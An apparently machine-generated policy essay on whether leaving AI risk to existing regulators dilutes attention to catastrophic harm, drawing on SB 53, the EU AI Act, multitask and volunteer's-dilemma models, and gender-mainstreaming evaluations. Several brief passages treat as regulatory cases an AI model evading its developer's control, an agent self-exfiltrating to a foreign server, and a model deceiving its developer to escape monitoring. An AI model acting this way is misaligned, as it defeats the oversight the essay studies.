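# Does spreading AI risk across existing regulators dilute attention to catastrophic harms?

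## Two ways to assign responsibility for AI risk

AI can cause harm in almost any field where people use it, and most of those fields already have a regulator. Financial supervisors oversee banks, medicines agencies oversee makers of medical devices, and energy regulators oversee power companies. A government worried about AI can leave each of these bodies to deal with it in its own field, or it can pass a law specifically about AI and perhaps set up a body to enforce it. Most governments that act do some of both. The choice matters most for the rarest and worst outcomes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The worry about relying on existing regulators is that all of them will treat these harms as a side issue.

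An existing regulator is a public body whose powers predate its work on AI. The sectoral approach leaves AI risk to these regulators, each within its own field. A dedicated AI regime is a law, a public body, or both, that a government creates specifically for AI.

European writers call a dedicated AI law "horizontal". The word describes what the law covers, not how many regulators share the work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. It classes an instrument as horizontal if its provisions apply to AI systems or models in any field, and as sectoral if it governs one field, such as finance or elections, and includes provisions on AI. The EU's AI Act is horizontal, while a bank supervisor's guidance on chatbots is sectoral. A country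 can have both, though they sometimes fit together awkwardly. South Korea has a horizontal AI statute, yet in July 2026 the only Korean provision on reporting serious AI incidents was in voluntary guidelines from the financial supervisor.

### One model in a bank, a hospital and a power company

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. A British bank uses it to sort loan applications, a hospital uses it to help read scans, and a power company uses it to plan maintenance. Britain is a useful example because it relies heavily on existing regulators to oversee AI. A Conservative government proposed this approach in a March 2023 white paper. According to *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, Labour has kept the approach but shifted the emphasis from enforcement towards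 promoting innovation.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the bank as a firm. It has ruled out special rules for AI and applies its existing ones, particularly those on internal governance and the accountability of senior managers, even when the bank buys its AI from another company. So it can ask who at the bank approved the lending tool and how the bank checks the results. Its guidance influences firms even without new legislation because, as Schwab and colleagues explain, they are already on a financial supervisor's register, and a firm that ignores the guidance can expect the supervisor to raise it at their next contact. The American developer in the example has no such relationship with the FCA.

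At the hospital, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the AI if it has a "medical purpose". Software that helps to read scans very likely counts as a medical device and must meet the device regulations before it goes on the market. The same model has no medical purpose when it draws up staff rotas, so the device rules do not apply. The energy regulator, Ofgem, considers its existing framework adequate and has given the companies it licenses extra guidance on governing and overseeing the AI they use.

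So all three regulators look at a product and the firm that runs it. A few British bodies also look at the model or its developer, but each examines only one aspect. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in every sector, has been seeking assurances from developers about the personal information in their training data. The Competition and Markets Authority has investigated partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Neither job involves finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

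The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, does test models for such dangers, but with the developers' consent. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that the institute is not a regulator. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or the disclosure of incidents. It also does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

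The gap matters because a model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues add that nobody can see the full range of those capabilities from any single application. A scan-reading tool, for example, doesn't show what information about viruses the underlying model can provide. A flaw in the model could also reach a bank, a hospital and a power company in the same week. Each would notice one odd failure and would tell, at most, its own regulator. The researchers found no body responsible for putting such reports together in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

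Sectoral regulation usually stops at the product, but a British cybersecurity bill may let it reach the model through a customer such as a power company. In October 2026 the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in a hostile opinion piece titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model, and the government could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models. The bill was still going through Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered amendments from the Lords (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

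### The model layer and the application layer

Writers on AI law place the American developer at the model layer, where models are built, and its British customers at the application layer, where models are used in particular products or services. Existing regulators mostly work at the application layer, since that is where their licensees are. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, applies at the model layer. MultiState (2025), a government-relations firm, described the law as unusual because it places duties on developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and not on the businesses that use their tools to deal with customers.

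In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that a general-purpose model makes a poor regulatory target. The same model can screen tenants, write children's stories and debug code, and the dangers differ in each case. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the amount of computing that went into it, which are easy to measure but may have little to do with harm. They conclude that rules built on such features are broad in scope but shallow in substance. They would rather regulate uses and their effects, and follow the whole "risk chain" behind a use instead of the AI system alone.

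This is persuasive for lending or hiring, where there is an identifiable firm, an established body of law and usually a regulator. It is less persuasive for catastrophic harms. Someone who asks a model for help with a nerve agent is not a licensed deployer in any sector, so no sector regulator supervises them. The risk-chain idea could still help, for instance through controls on whoever sells the chemicals. But a model's capabilities and the requests it refuses are determined at the model layer, where a regulator confined to products has no authority.

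### Catastrophic harm and the events that trigger a duty

Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, including harm from weapons, cyberattack or loss of control over AI. Legislators need something sharper, and SB 53 offers one version. In the text held by a public database of AI laws, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

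- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

Under this law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could already get elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

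The figure of 50 is a political choice. The threshold was 100 in an earlier draft analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The phrase "single incident" probably narrows the definition more than the number does. A lending system that treats a hundred thousand applicants slightly unfairly falls outside the definition, because the harm builds up slowly and involves none of the three kinds of conduct. Existing regulators are well placed to deal with such harm, so how well or badly they handle AI in lending is weak evidence of how they would handle a catastrophe.

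EU law uses the term "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The classification rule contains no casualty figure. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and the Commission can also designate other models. Both laws therefore use training compute as a proxy for danger, a practice that Wang and colleagues distrust.

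A trigger is the event or property that brings a legal duty or power into play. The "medical purpose" at the hospital is a trigger. So is a breach of personal data, which European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report to the authority. Existing regulators tend to keep their old triggers when they take on AI. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI incident may set off none of them, even when the damage is grave, if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money. An AI agent that copied itself from a laboratory's computers to a server abroad could be such an incident.

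Regulators can adapt existing reporting triggers to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told the firms that report to it to file when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises a suspicion. Triggers written specifically for AI also have gaps. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", usually within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

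### The main jurisdictions in December 2026

The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 bills for the parliamentary session but contained no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he did so because a law passed by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology from overseas. The European Union has the AI Act, with a separate tier of duties for the most capable general-purpose models, though in 2026 its legislators agreed to limit the Act where sectoral product law already contains similar requirements. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, and competing bills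 are before Congress. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the state's SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Elsewhere, AI governance falls mostly to older institutions. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues found governing AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, 113 existed before they took on that role.

### Three claims to test

People who say that the sectoral approach neglects catastrophic harm may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

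Critics of spreading AI risk across regulators may mean that it causes dilution, where a problem receives less priority, effort or money because it was given to a body with other main tasks. This is a claim about how organisations behave, so the relevant evidence is staffing, budgets, inspections and what a regulator drops in a busy year. A fair test compares the regulator with a single-purpose body that has the same resources. Comparing an energy regulator that has two AI specialists with an agency that has two hundred mostly shows a difference in budgets. Spreading the work also does not always reduce total resources. Twelve regulators with five specialists each have sixty between them, but some of the sixty would still need to spend their time on catastrophic harm.

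They may instead mean an accountability gap, in which several bodies share a responsibility and nobody can make any one of them answer for a failure. This can happen even when all of them are well funded and working hard. The test is whether a minister, a court or a parliament can name the body that should have acted after a failure or near miss. The right comparison here is an arrangement with a clear lead, which could be a new agency or an existing regulator.

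Or they may mean that some risks fall within no existing body's legal powers. This is the easiest claim to check, largely by reading statutes, and much of the British criticism is of this kind. In 2024 an earlier Commons committee judged the sectoral approach to be right but warned that gaps could emerge in regulators' ability to protect the public, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps, including no statutory power to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. These tasks were not diluted, because no regulator had been given them. More money for Ofgem would not close the gaps, but new legislation could, including by giving the powers to an existing body. The relevant comparison is with what dedicated laws actually cover,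 including the odd conditions that trigger them.

The choice of baseline can predetermine the verdict on all three claims. The sectoral approach looks poor compared with an imaginary agency with full powers, expert staff and no other duties, but good compared with no oversight. The comparison should also include drawbacks such as delayed model releases. Smith cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK has no AI act, so the EU's act can explain at most part of the 11%.

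Real AI agencies are also weaker than the hypothetical one. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies, 31 of which governments had created specifically for AI. Only four of those 31 have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far has only been proposed in a bill. Nearly half of all 144 bodies have such powers.

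## What theory predicts when a regulator is given one more task

When a government adds AI to the duties of an energy or financial regulator, the new work competes with the old for staff and senior managers' attention. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have written about this kind of competition since the 1960s, mostly without AI in mind. Some of their models imply that the rarest and worst risks will get less attention, while others imply that spreading a task across many bodies makes failure less likely. Each result depends on assumptions that may or may not fit AI.

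### Effort goes to the task that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the model that much of the later work uses. A principal, such as an employer, hands work to an agent but can't see how hard the agent tries, so the principal relies on imperfect signs of the results. In older models the agent had one task, and a bonus for good results made the agent work harder but also made the agent's income riskier. With several tasks, a bonus also affects how the agent divides attention between them. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

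The formal version treats effort as a single pool, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome for the agent. It also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and, up to that amount, don't mind how they divide it. If a job has one part that is essential but impossible to measure and another that is measurable, an agent on a fixed wage is willing to follow instructions and do some of each. With any bonus for the measurable part, however small, the agent loses income by spending time on the essential part and stops doing it. The best contract therefore has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders extra money for finishing on time, since the builder might meet the deadline but take no care over the work.

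The collapse is total only because time on one task substitutes perfectly for time on the other. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable one can help both. An inspector who visits a power company to check routine records may also notice that nobody there knows how to switch off the AI that plans maintenance. But handling complaints about loan decisions teaches an inspector little about pathogens, so rewarding that work is unlikely to help with both.

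A milder version of the effect appears when each task has diminishing returns. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff-days to divide between routine cases (x days) and rare disasters (y days). Its credit with ministers, legislators and the press is 10√x + θ·10√y, where θ is the credit for good work on disasters relative to equally good work on routine cases. The regulator does best when one more day would earn the same credit on either task, which means 5/√x = 5θ/√y. So y = θ²x and, since the days add up to 100:

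y = 100θ² / (1 + θ²)

The regulator spends 50 days on disasters at θ = 1, 20 days at θ = 0.5, and about one day at θ = 0.1, even though nobody in the example is lazy or corrupt.

θ is likely to be low for catastrophic harm. A regulator that closes 400 cases in a year can report that number. But if a disaster happens on average once in fifty years, a diligent regulator and an idle one will have the same record in most years.

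A small share of staff time doesn't by itself prove neglect, though. If a day on disasters is worth a tenth of a day on routine cases, the regulator that spends one day on disasters has made the right choice. If the two are worth the same, society gets about 109 units of value from that split, compared with 141 from an even split. A critic has to show that the regulator gets less credit for preventing disasters than prevention is worth, which is harder than counting staff.

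The example also shows why a bigger general budget is an inefficient remedy. With θ at 0.1, the regulator would need about 2,020 staff-days before it chose to spend 20 of them on disasters. A rule reserving 20 of the original 100 staff-days for disasters would achieve the same result. Lowering the credit for routine cases would also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that weakening the rewards for competing tasks is a general alternative to rewarding the neglected one, but in their model agents with weaker rewards work less overall.

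They also ask how a principal should divide many small tasks between two agents. They conclude that each task should have one responsible agent, and that one agent should take the tasks that are easiest to measure while the other takes the hardest. The principal can then reward the first agent strongly without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. Applied to AI, this favours making a separate body responsible for catastrophic risk, either a new agency or a unit with a protected budget inside an existing one. But the model assumes two identical agents, equally able to do any task. A medicines regulator and a bank supervisor have different expertise, and the model leaves out this expertise, which is the main thing existing regulators have to offer.

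### Agencies with several goals

Legislatures can't pay agencies a bonus, but they can influence them more crudely by calling an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, cutting its budget or shrinking its jurisdiction. On this basis, Biber (2009) applied the multitask model to American federal agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. He predicts that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with goals that are easier to measure.

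The prediction can hold even when the agency shares the legislature's aims. The legislature can't be certain that the agency does, so it monitors and rewards what it can see, and those rewards distort the agency's work. This can happen without capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, or slack, in which officials do less than they could.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which has to provide timber, grazing and recreation while protecting water and wildlife. Some observers have accused it of putting timber first. Yet *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting 2002), citing a 1960 study, describes the service as having historically handled a vast range of dissimilar tasks with great success. Both descriptions may be fair, since an agency can perform well on most of its tasks and still neglect one that nobody measures.

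American law also has a close parallel to the sectoral approach to AI. The National Environmental Policy Act requires every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its actions, whatever its main job. Other laws give agencies similarly broad duties on paperwork, freedom of information and small businesses. Biber's theory implies that agencies will come to neglect such duties wherever the duties obstruct their main work and compliance is hard to check. Evaluators of gender policy call this pattern "policy evaporation".

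An agency could in principle stop neglecting a goal by finding a way to measure it, but Biber doubts that many will. Some goals are hard to measure, such as protecting rare species that are difficult to find and count. Agencies also recruit people who believe in the original mission, and those people have little reason to develop measures that would draw resources away from it. Tests of what AI models can do are an attempt at this kind of measurement. A regulator could report to a legislature that it had tested twelve models for whether they give help with pathogens. It would then have a reason to maximise the number of tests, which isn't quite the same as reducing the risk.

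If the agency won't change by itself, Biber offers the legislature several options:

- It can take the decision back, which uses up the time that delegation was meant to save.
- It can split the agency, if the goals are separable enough.
- It can order the agency to develop better information about the neglected goal, and risk resistance from its staff.
- It can have a second agency comment on the first one's decisions, an arrangement Biber calls "agency as lobbyist".
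- It can give the second agency power to block those decisions ("agency as regulator"), as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can when another agency's project threatens an endangered species.

A stronger outside check makes minimum compliance more likely but also brings more litigation and delay. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could advise Ofgem on the models used by power companies, or it could have a veto. Ofgem could keep regulating energy under either arrangement.

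Some agencies try to avoid extra tasks. Ting recounts the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observations that the FBI resisted joining narcotics investigations and that the US Navy and Air Force historically neglected sealift and airlift. These tasks were close to the organisations' existing work and could have brought them more money, but Wilson argued that new tasks threaten an agency's sense of mission and give it new ways to fail. A regulator may therefore neglect AI risk even if the subject is technically close to its field. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) offers statistical support for this concern, finding that US federal agencies with more programmes performed worse.

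### When many regulators could act

When several regulators could act on a problem, all of them can neglect it even if each thinks it serious. In 2003 the law professor Buzbee named this the "regulatory commons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which too many users exhaust a shared pasture or fishery. Buzbee's regulators instead share an opportunity to regulate, and none of them takes it. This can happen when many regulators might have jurisdiction over a harm, none has primary responsibility, and the limits of their jurisdictions don't match the harm's causes and effects. A general-purpose model made in America and used by a British bank, hospital and power company comes close to meeting all three conditions.

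People who want action don't know where to turn, so they divide their demands among regulators, and each regulator underestimates the public's concern. A regulator that acts can't control the others, whose decisions may make its rules ineffective, and it can claim little credit. If it doesn't act, it is unlikely to be blamed. Buzbee expects periods of inattention interrupted by regulation after a crisis, which is sometimes strict, so the theory is compatible with complaints about overregulation.

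In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied the same kind of waiting as a game. Any of n players can volunteer, at a cost c, to provide everyone with a benefit b that is larger than c. Each would prefer that someone else volunteer, but would rather do it than have nobody do it. Each player's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. Diekmann connected the outcome with "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968 in experiments on whether bystanders help.

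If the players are alike and can't agree in advance who will act, each acts with some probability. Call the chance that a given player waits q. Acting brings b − c for certain, while waiting brings b unless all the other n − 1 players wait too. In equilibrium the two are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose any of n regulators can deal with a risk. Each gets a benefit b if at least one of them acts, but those that act also bear a cost c, which is smaller than b. If they decide independently and are all equally likely to act, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, where q is the chance that a given regulator doesn't act. The chance that nobody acts, qⁿ, is then (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is 30% of the benefit, a single regulator always acts because no other can act in its place. With two regulators, each acts 70% of the time and the chance that neither does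 is 9%. With ten, each acts only about 13% of the time and the chance that nobody does is 26%.

*Let George Do It*, a later paper, notes that the equilibrium chance of no volunteer always rises with the size of the group, most steeply when the group is small. Three bodies have a 16% chance of inaction, and a hundred have just under 30%. If the game describes regulators at all, reducing their number from ten to five would lower the chance of inaction only from 26% to 22%, while having one clear lead would lower it much more.

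Real groups often do better than the formula predicts. In experiments, individuals are less likely to volunteer as the group grows, but they still volunteer more often than they would in equilibrium, and larger groups have not proved more likely to end up with no volunteer. Regulators can also talk to each other, which Diekmann's players can't, but that may lead to delay. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, considered players who can watch one another, each of whom decides how long to wait in the hope that someone else acts first. Such a delay could matter a great deal if an AI agent is already running out of control on other people's computers.

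The game has better equilibria, in which one particular player acts and the rest rely on it, but the players need to know beforehand who that player is. A statute can name that player as the lead. The lead must also find it worthwhile to act. If preventing disasters earns it so little credit that c exceeds b, even a single body will not act, which is the multitask problem again.

### The case for overlap

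Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) makes the classic case for duplication in government. It opens with a pilot who landed a plane with a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau argued that redundancy makes airliners reliable, and that reformers who remove every overlap from government remove the same protection.

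John von Neumann supplied the underlying mathematics by showing that enough unreliable parts can make a reliable whole. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau adds that modest increases in redundancy bring disproportionate gains in reliability, so the cost may be manageable. Suppose ten regulators each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a risk. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one notices about 89% of the time, a rate that a single agency would find hard to match.

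Overlap also exposes mistakes. In the same essay, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau says that an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts could not detect its own errors. The blog, which covers American military procurement, gives rocket launches as an example. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million on average for a launch, and learned only after SpaceX built a competing rocket that one could cost less than $100 million. If a single AI agency wrongly judged a model safe, the mistake might go uncorrected for a long time. This is an argument against making one new body responsible for all AI risk, and those who propose one ought to answer it.

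But the 89% depends on the ten regulators missing different things. A Boeing 747 can fly fairly safely on one of its four engines, so losing all four seemed close to impossible until volcanic ash stopped every engine on a British Airways flight near Jakarta. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, gives the general rule that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of one event disabling every part.

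A shared legal limit can cause all the regulators to miss the same risk. If all ten may examine only finished products, and the danger is the information about viruses contained in the underlying model, the chance that one of them finds it is close to zero. If there is an even chance that a new risk falls outside the powers of all ten, the chance that at least one notices it is about 45%, and adding ninety regulators with the same powers would raise that only to 50%. Redundancy is much more promising for a flaw that appears in use, because a bank, a hospital and a power company use a model for different tasks and may see different symptoms.

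An official, unlike an engine, might do less when others share the task. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows that adding redundancy can make a system involving people less reliable, because some of them free-ride. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly warned that extra security guards can share the same error, leave the work to each other, or make everyone feel safe enough to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's hypotheses.

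Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, revised the theory of redundancy to let agencies choose their own policies and levels of effort. In this version, redundancy helps a legislature most when the agencies disagree with its aims. If even one agency roughly shares those aims, extra agencies add less, and several may achieve less than one because each leaves the work to the rest. Redundancy may also be unnecessary if the legislature can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. So the case for redundancy is weaker in a country that already has one committed and competent AI body than in a country whose regulators are all reluctant.

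Landau's argument is mainly about noticing a problem and Diekmann's game is about acting on it, so the two examples can be combined. At least one of ten regulators notices a risk 89% of the time. If they tell each other but nobody leads, someone acts in 74% of those cases, so the group responds to about 66% of risks. If the same ten report to a designated lead that always acts, the figure returns to 89%. A lone agency with a 20% chance of noticing would respond to only 20%, and it would have to notice about two risks in three to match the leaderless group. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that the choice between one regulator and many is partly a false one, because many bodies can watch for trouble while one has the duty to respond.

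### What existing regulators know

The simplest argument for making an existing regulator responsible for AI is that it already understands the field. Ting's 2002 paper treats such expertise as the obvious explanation of how legislatures assign tasks, but shows that this explanation often fails. In the 1930s, American policymakers couldn't tell whether food and drug advertising belonged with the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Trade Commission. The Social Security Administration later handled disability insurance poorly, even though it already ran the retirement scheme.

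Sector expertise probably matters most when a catastrophe would involve a particular industry. An energy regulator knows which failures could black out a region, and an AI specialist would need years to learn that. Sector expertise matters less when a private individual, whom no sector regulator supervises, asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen.

In Ting's own model, a legislature that wants more effort on two tasks than an agency would choose can assign both to one agency and reward it only when both succeed. This motivates the agency more than rewarding each task separately. Separating the tasks works better when the agency would otherwise spend too much on one, because a separate budget stops it from taking money from the other. The model assumes that the legislature can tell, at least roughly, whether each task succeeded. If a disaster is expected once in fifty years, prevention will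 appear successful in almost every year, so the combined reward would depend mostly on the routine work.

*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) makes a different case for combined missions. In its formal model, competing roles confuse an agency about its priorities and harm performance. Separating the roles can still be worse if the underlying tasks need coordination, and that need grows in the same situations where confusion does the most damage. For example, withdrawing a dangerous AI model from a hospital would require close contact between someone who understands the danger and someone who knows which patients will go without a scan.

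### Observations that would separate the theories

Nearly all of these theories are consistent with a regulator having done nothing about catastrophic AI risk, so the useful evidence for distinguishing between them is what happens when conditions change.

Dilution requires that tasks compete for the same staff, that managers are free to move people between them, and that preventing disasters earns less credit than it is worth. If those conditions hold, work on catastrophic risk should be the first to shrink in a year with many routine cases. It should grow when a parliamentary committee starts asking about it every year, and its share of the budget should stay about the same when the general budget grows. If a regulator keeps up this work through a busy year without protected money or outside pressure, that is evidence against dilution.

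A regulatory commons exists only if several bodies have relevant powers, none is the recognised lead, and at least one would act if it were alone. Letters between regulators could reveal it, especially if each names another as the proper authority. The clearest test is to appoint a lead and change nothing else. If work then begins, the bodies had been waiting for each other. If nothing happens, the lead either gains too little from acting or lacks the legal power to act. Offering it more money and credit would distinguish the two, since these would prompt it to act only in the first case.

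Redundancy requires regulators to miss different things and to pass on what they find, which can't be tested by auditing them one at a time. Imagine ten regulators that each notice one incident in five. Only about 11% of incidents escape all ten if their failures are independent, but 80% do if they all miss the same ones. Each regulator notices the same share of incidents in both cases, so an auditor would have to check which of the ten noticed each incident on a single list.

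## Evaluations of mainstreaming in gender, environment and climate policy

For decades, governments and aid agencies have asked departments that build roads, make loans or subsidise farms to promote gender equality, protect the environment and prepare for climate change as part of their ordinary work, instead of leaving each aim to a separate programme. Officials call this mainstreaming. It is the approach most similar to sectoral AI regulation that evaluators have studied at length, so it offers a first check on whether spreading a task across existing bodies dilutes attention to it.

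Researchers in this field often distinguish policy outputs (the plans, rules or procedures a body adopts) from policy outcomes (the measures it carries out). If a city adds flood risk to its planning guidelines and later builds an embankment, the revised guidelines are an output and the embankment is an outcome. Few of the studies show whether fewer homes then flood.

### Why separate units gave way to mainstreaming

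In the 1970s, before gender mainstreaming, the World Bank, the American aid agency USAID and other donors set up separate offices for "women in development". *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011) reports that the USAID office was meant to bring women into all the agency's projects, but its programme budget was usually a million dollars a year or less. It had no project money or technical help to offer, so it could only urge colleagues to act. The agency's missions abroad resisted and became skilled at complying on paper. Across aid agencies, women's projects were often small additions to programmes whose main design stayed the same.

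Environment ministries had a similar difficulty, because much of the pollution they wanted to reduce came from other ministries' decisions on energy, transport and farming. In 1987 the UN's Brundtland Commission proposed making the main economic and sectoral agencies directly responsible for the environmental effects of their policies and budgets (Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues, *Policy Integration*, 2020). Since 1997, the EU's treaties have required it to integrate environmental protection into its other policies.

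This history should worry people who want a dedicated AI body, because one that could only advise energy and medicines regulators might end up much like USAID's women's office.

When the UN's Economic and Social Council defined gender mainstreaming in 1997, it stated that the approach did not replace specialist units or programmes aimed at women. Many agencies cut their specialists anyway, so evaluators have often assessed mainstreaming without the specialist support its designers intended.

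### Policy evaporation in aid agencies

In their review for the African Development Bank, Risby and Todd collected about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010, mostly through an OECD database, and kept the 26 that looked at gender across a whole organisation or theme. They left out evaluations of single projects, and they left out managers' reviews of their own work because they considered these insufficiently independent. They coded each report for evidence on four conditions they thought mainstreaming needed: committed leaders, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and a system of incentives and accountability.

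Their central finding was "policy evaporation", in which a commitment made at the top of an organisation disappears before it reaches the work on the ground. Minto and Mergaert (2018), in *Gender Mainstreaming and Evaluation in the EU*, credit the term to a 1997 article by Longwe. In the aid agencies, evaporation followed a fairly regular course. Leaders made strong commitments around the time of the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing, and agencies appointed staff and wrote manuals. By the end of the decade, senior managers had largely lost interest, and poverty targets, corruption and later climate change replaced gender as priorities. One evaluation summarised the staff's view as "When you have 50 priorities, you have none", and 16 of the 26 evaluations cited overload or competing priorities as a cause.

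The Norwegian aid agency is an extreme case. It adopted a gender strategy in 1997 and then an action plan, which later evaluators could not find in its archive. They had to rely on a former gender adviser's memory, and concluded that the plan had "died a quiet death".

Cutting specialist staff was an easy way to save money. Evaluations of eight agencies reported that managers had closed gender units, cut or failed to replace specialists, or relied on a few junior or part-time staff. The Asian Development Bank's policy called for four specialists, but the bank had two between 2005 and 2008. Britain's aid department, DFID, ended its separate, compulsory gender training in the late 1990s and planned to cover the subject in its technical courses instead. Nobody followed up on the plan, and the training effectively stopped. When evaluators visited DFID's offices for Bosnia and Kosovo, India and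 Nigeria, no staff member could recall having received any gender training.

The evaluations found similar problems with the tools. Gender analysis, which assesses how a project will affect women and men differently, was supposed to be the basis of everything else, but 22 of the 26 evaluations found too little of it. At the Canadian agency, 23% of projects had no such analysis and another 67% had one that fell short of the agency's own policy, so about one in ten complied. Dutch officials had to put each proposal through a screening test, which some of them regarded as "an administrative ritual", and attention to women tended to disappear once a project had passed.

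Education and health were the main exceptions. Staff and partner governments could easily see why gender mattered to a school or a maternity clinic, and they could count the girls enrolled or the mothers treated. In infrastructure, where the connection was less obvious, field staff often found the tools unhelpful. The multitask model predicts this pattern because it implies that people put effort into what others can measure. The pattern also fits the simpler explanation that staff put effort into work when they understand its purpose.

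Most of the evaluations blamed missing incentives. Senior managers at UNICEF, for instance, said that nobody rewarded them for promoting gender equality. Risby and Todd warned that the benefits of accountability systems, the apparent remedy, were "almost entirely hypothetical", because no agency had a coherent system to evaluate. The World Bank drew up an elaborate one in 2001 but never put it into practice. The Bank's evaluators reported almost the same failures in 1995, 2005 and 2010.

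This review supports only cautious conclusions, because the agencies kept so few records of results that most evaluators could describe only procedures, and because Risby and Todd did not formally grade the quality of the evaluations. A second synthesis, the Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Gender Equality and Development Evaluation Units* (2012), is somewhat more positive. It covers 11 agencies and reports important contributions, particularly in girls' and women's education and access to economic opportunities, but weak results in reproductive health and decision-making. It isn't independent of the first review, though, because it draws on several of the same evaluations and counts the African Development Bank review as one of its 11. It also found that evaluators disagreed widely about what mainstreaming meant.

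### Wider coverage with less depth

By the 2020s, few development bank projects ignored gender altogether. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, compared evaluations of four banks published in 2024 and early 2025. In 2012, 49% of the Asian Development Bank's operations and 44% of the World Bank's included some gender element at the design stage. By 2023 the figures were 99% and 93%.

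The banks achieved this by having staff score each proposed project on how well it deals with gender, which lets a bank track how many projects pass. But the score applies to the project's design, the stage that matters most for getting a loan approved. A project needs only the minimum score to pass. At the World Bank, low-scoring projects became more common relative to ambitious ones. A low-scoring project might count its female beneficiaries and consult some women without doing anything about inequality. Staff at the Asian Development Bank added meaningless gender indicators to get projects approved. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas, the time and money for designing projects fell as compliance with gender mainstreaming rose.

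The African Development Bank had the same problem. In a 2014 action plan, it blamed policy evaporation for the failures of most development organisations, but its evaluators found that projects with nominal actions and no discernible effect on equality could still count as having mainstreamed gender (African Development Bank, 2020).

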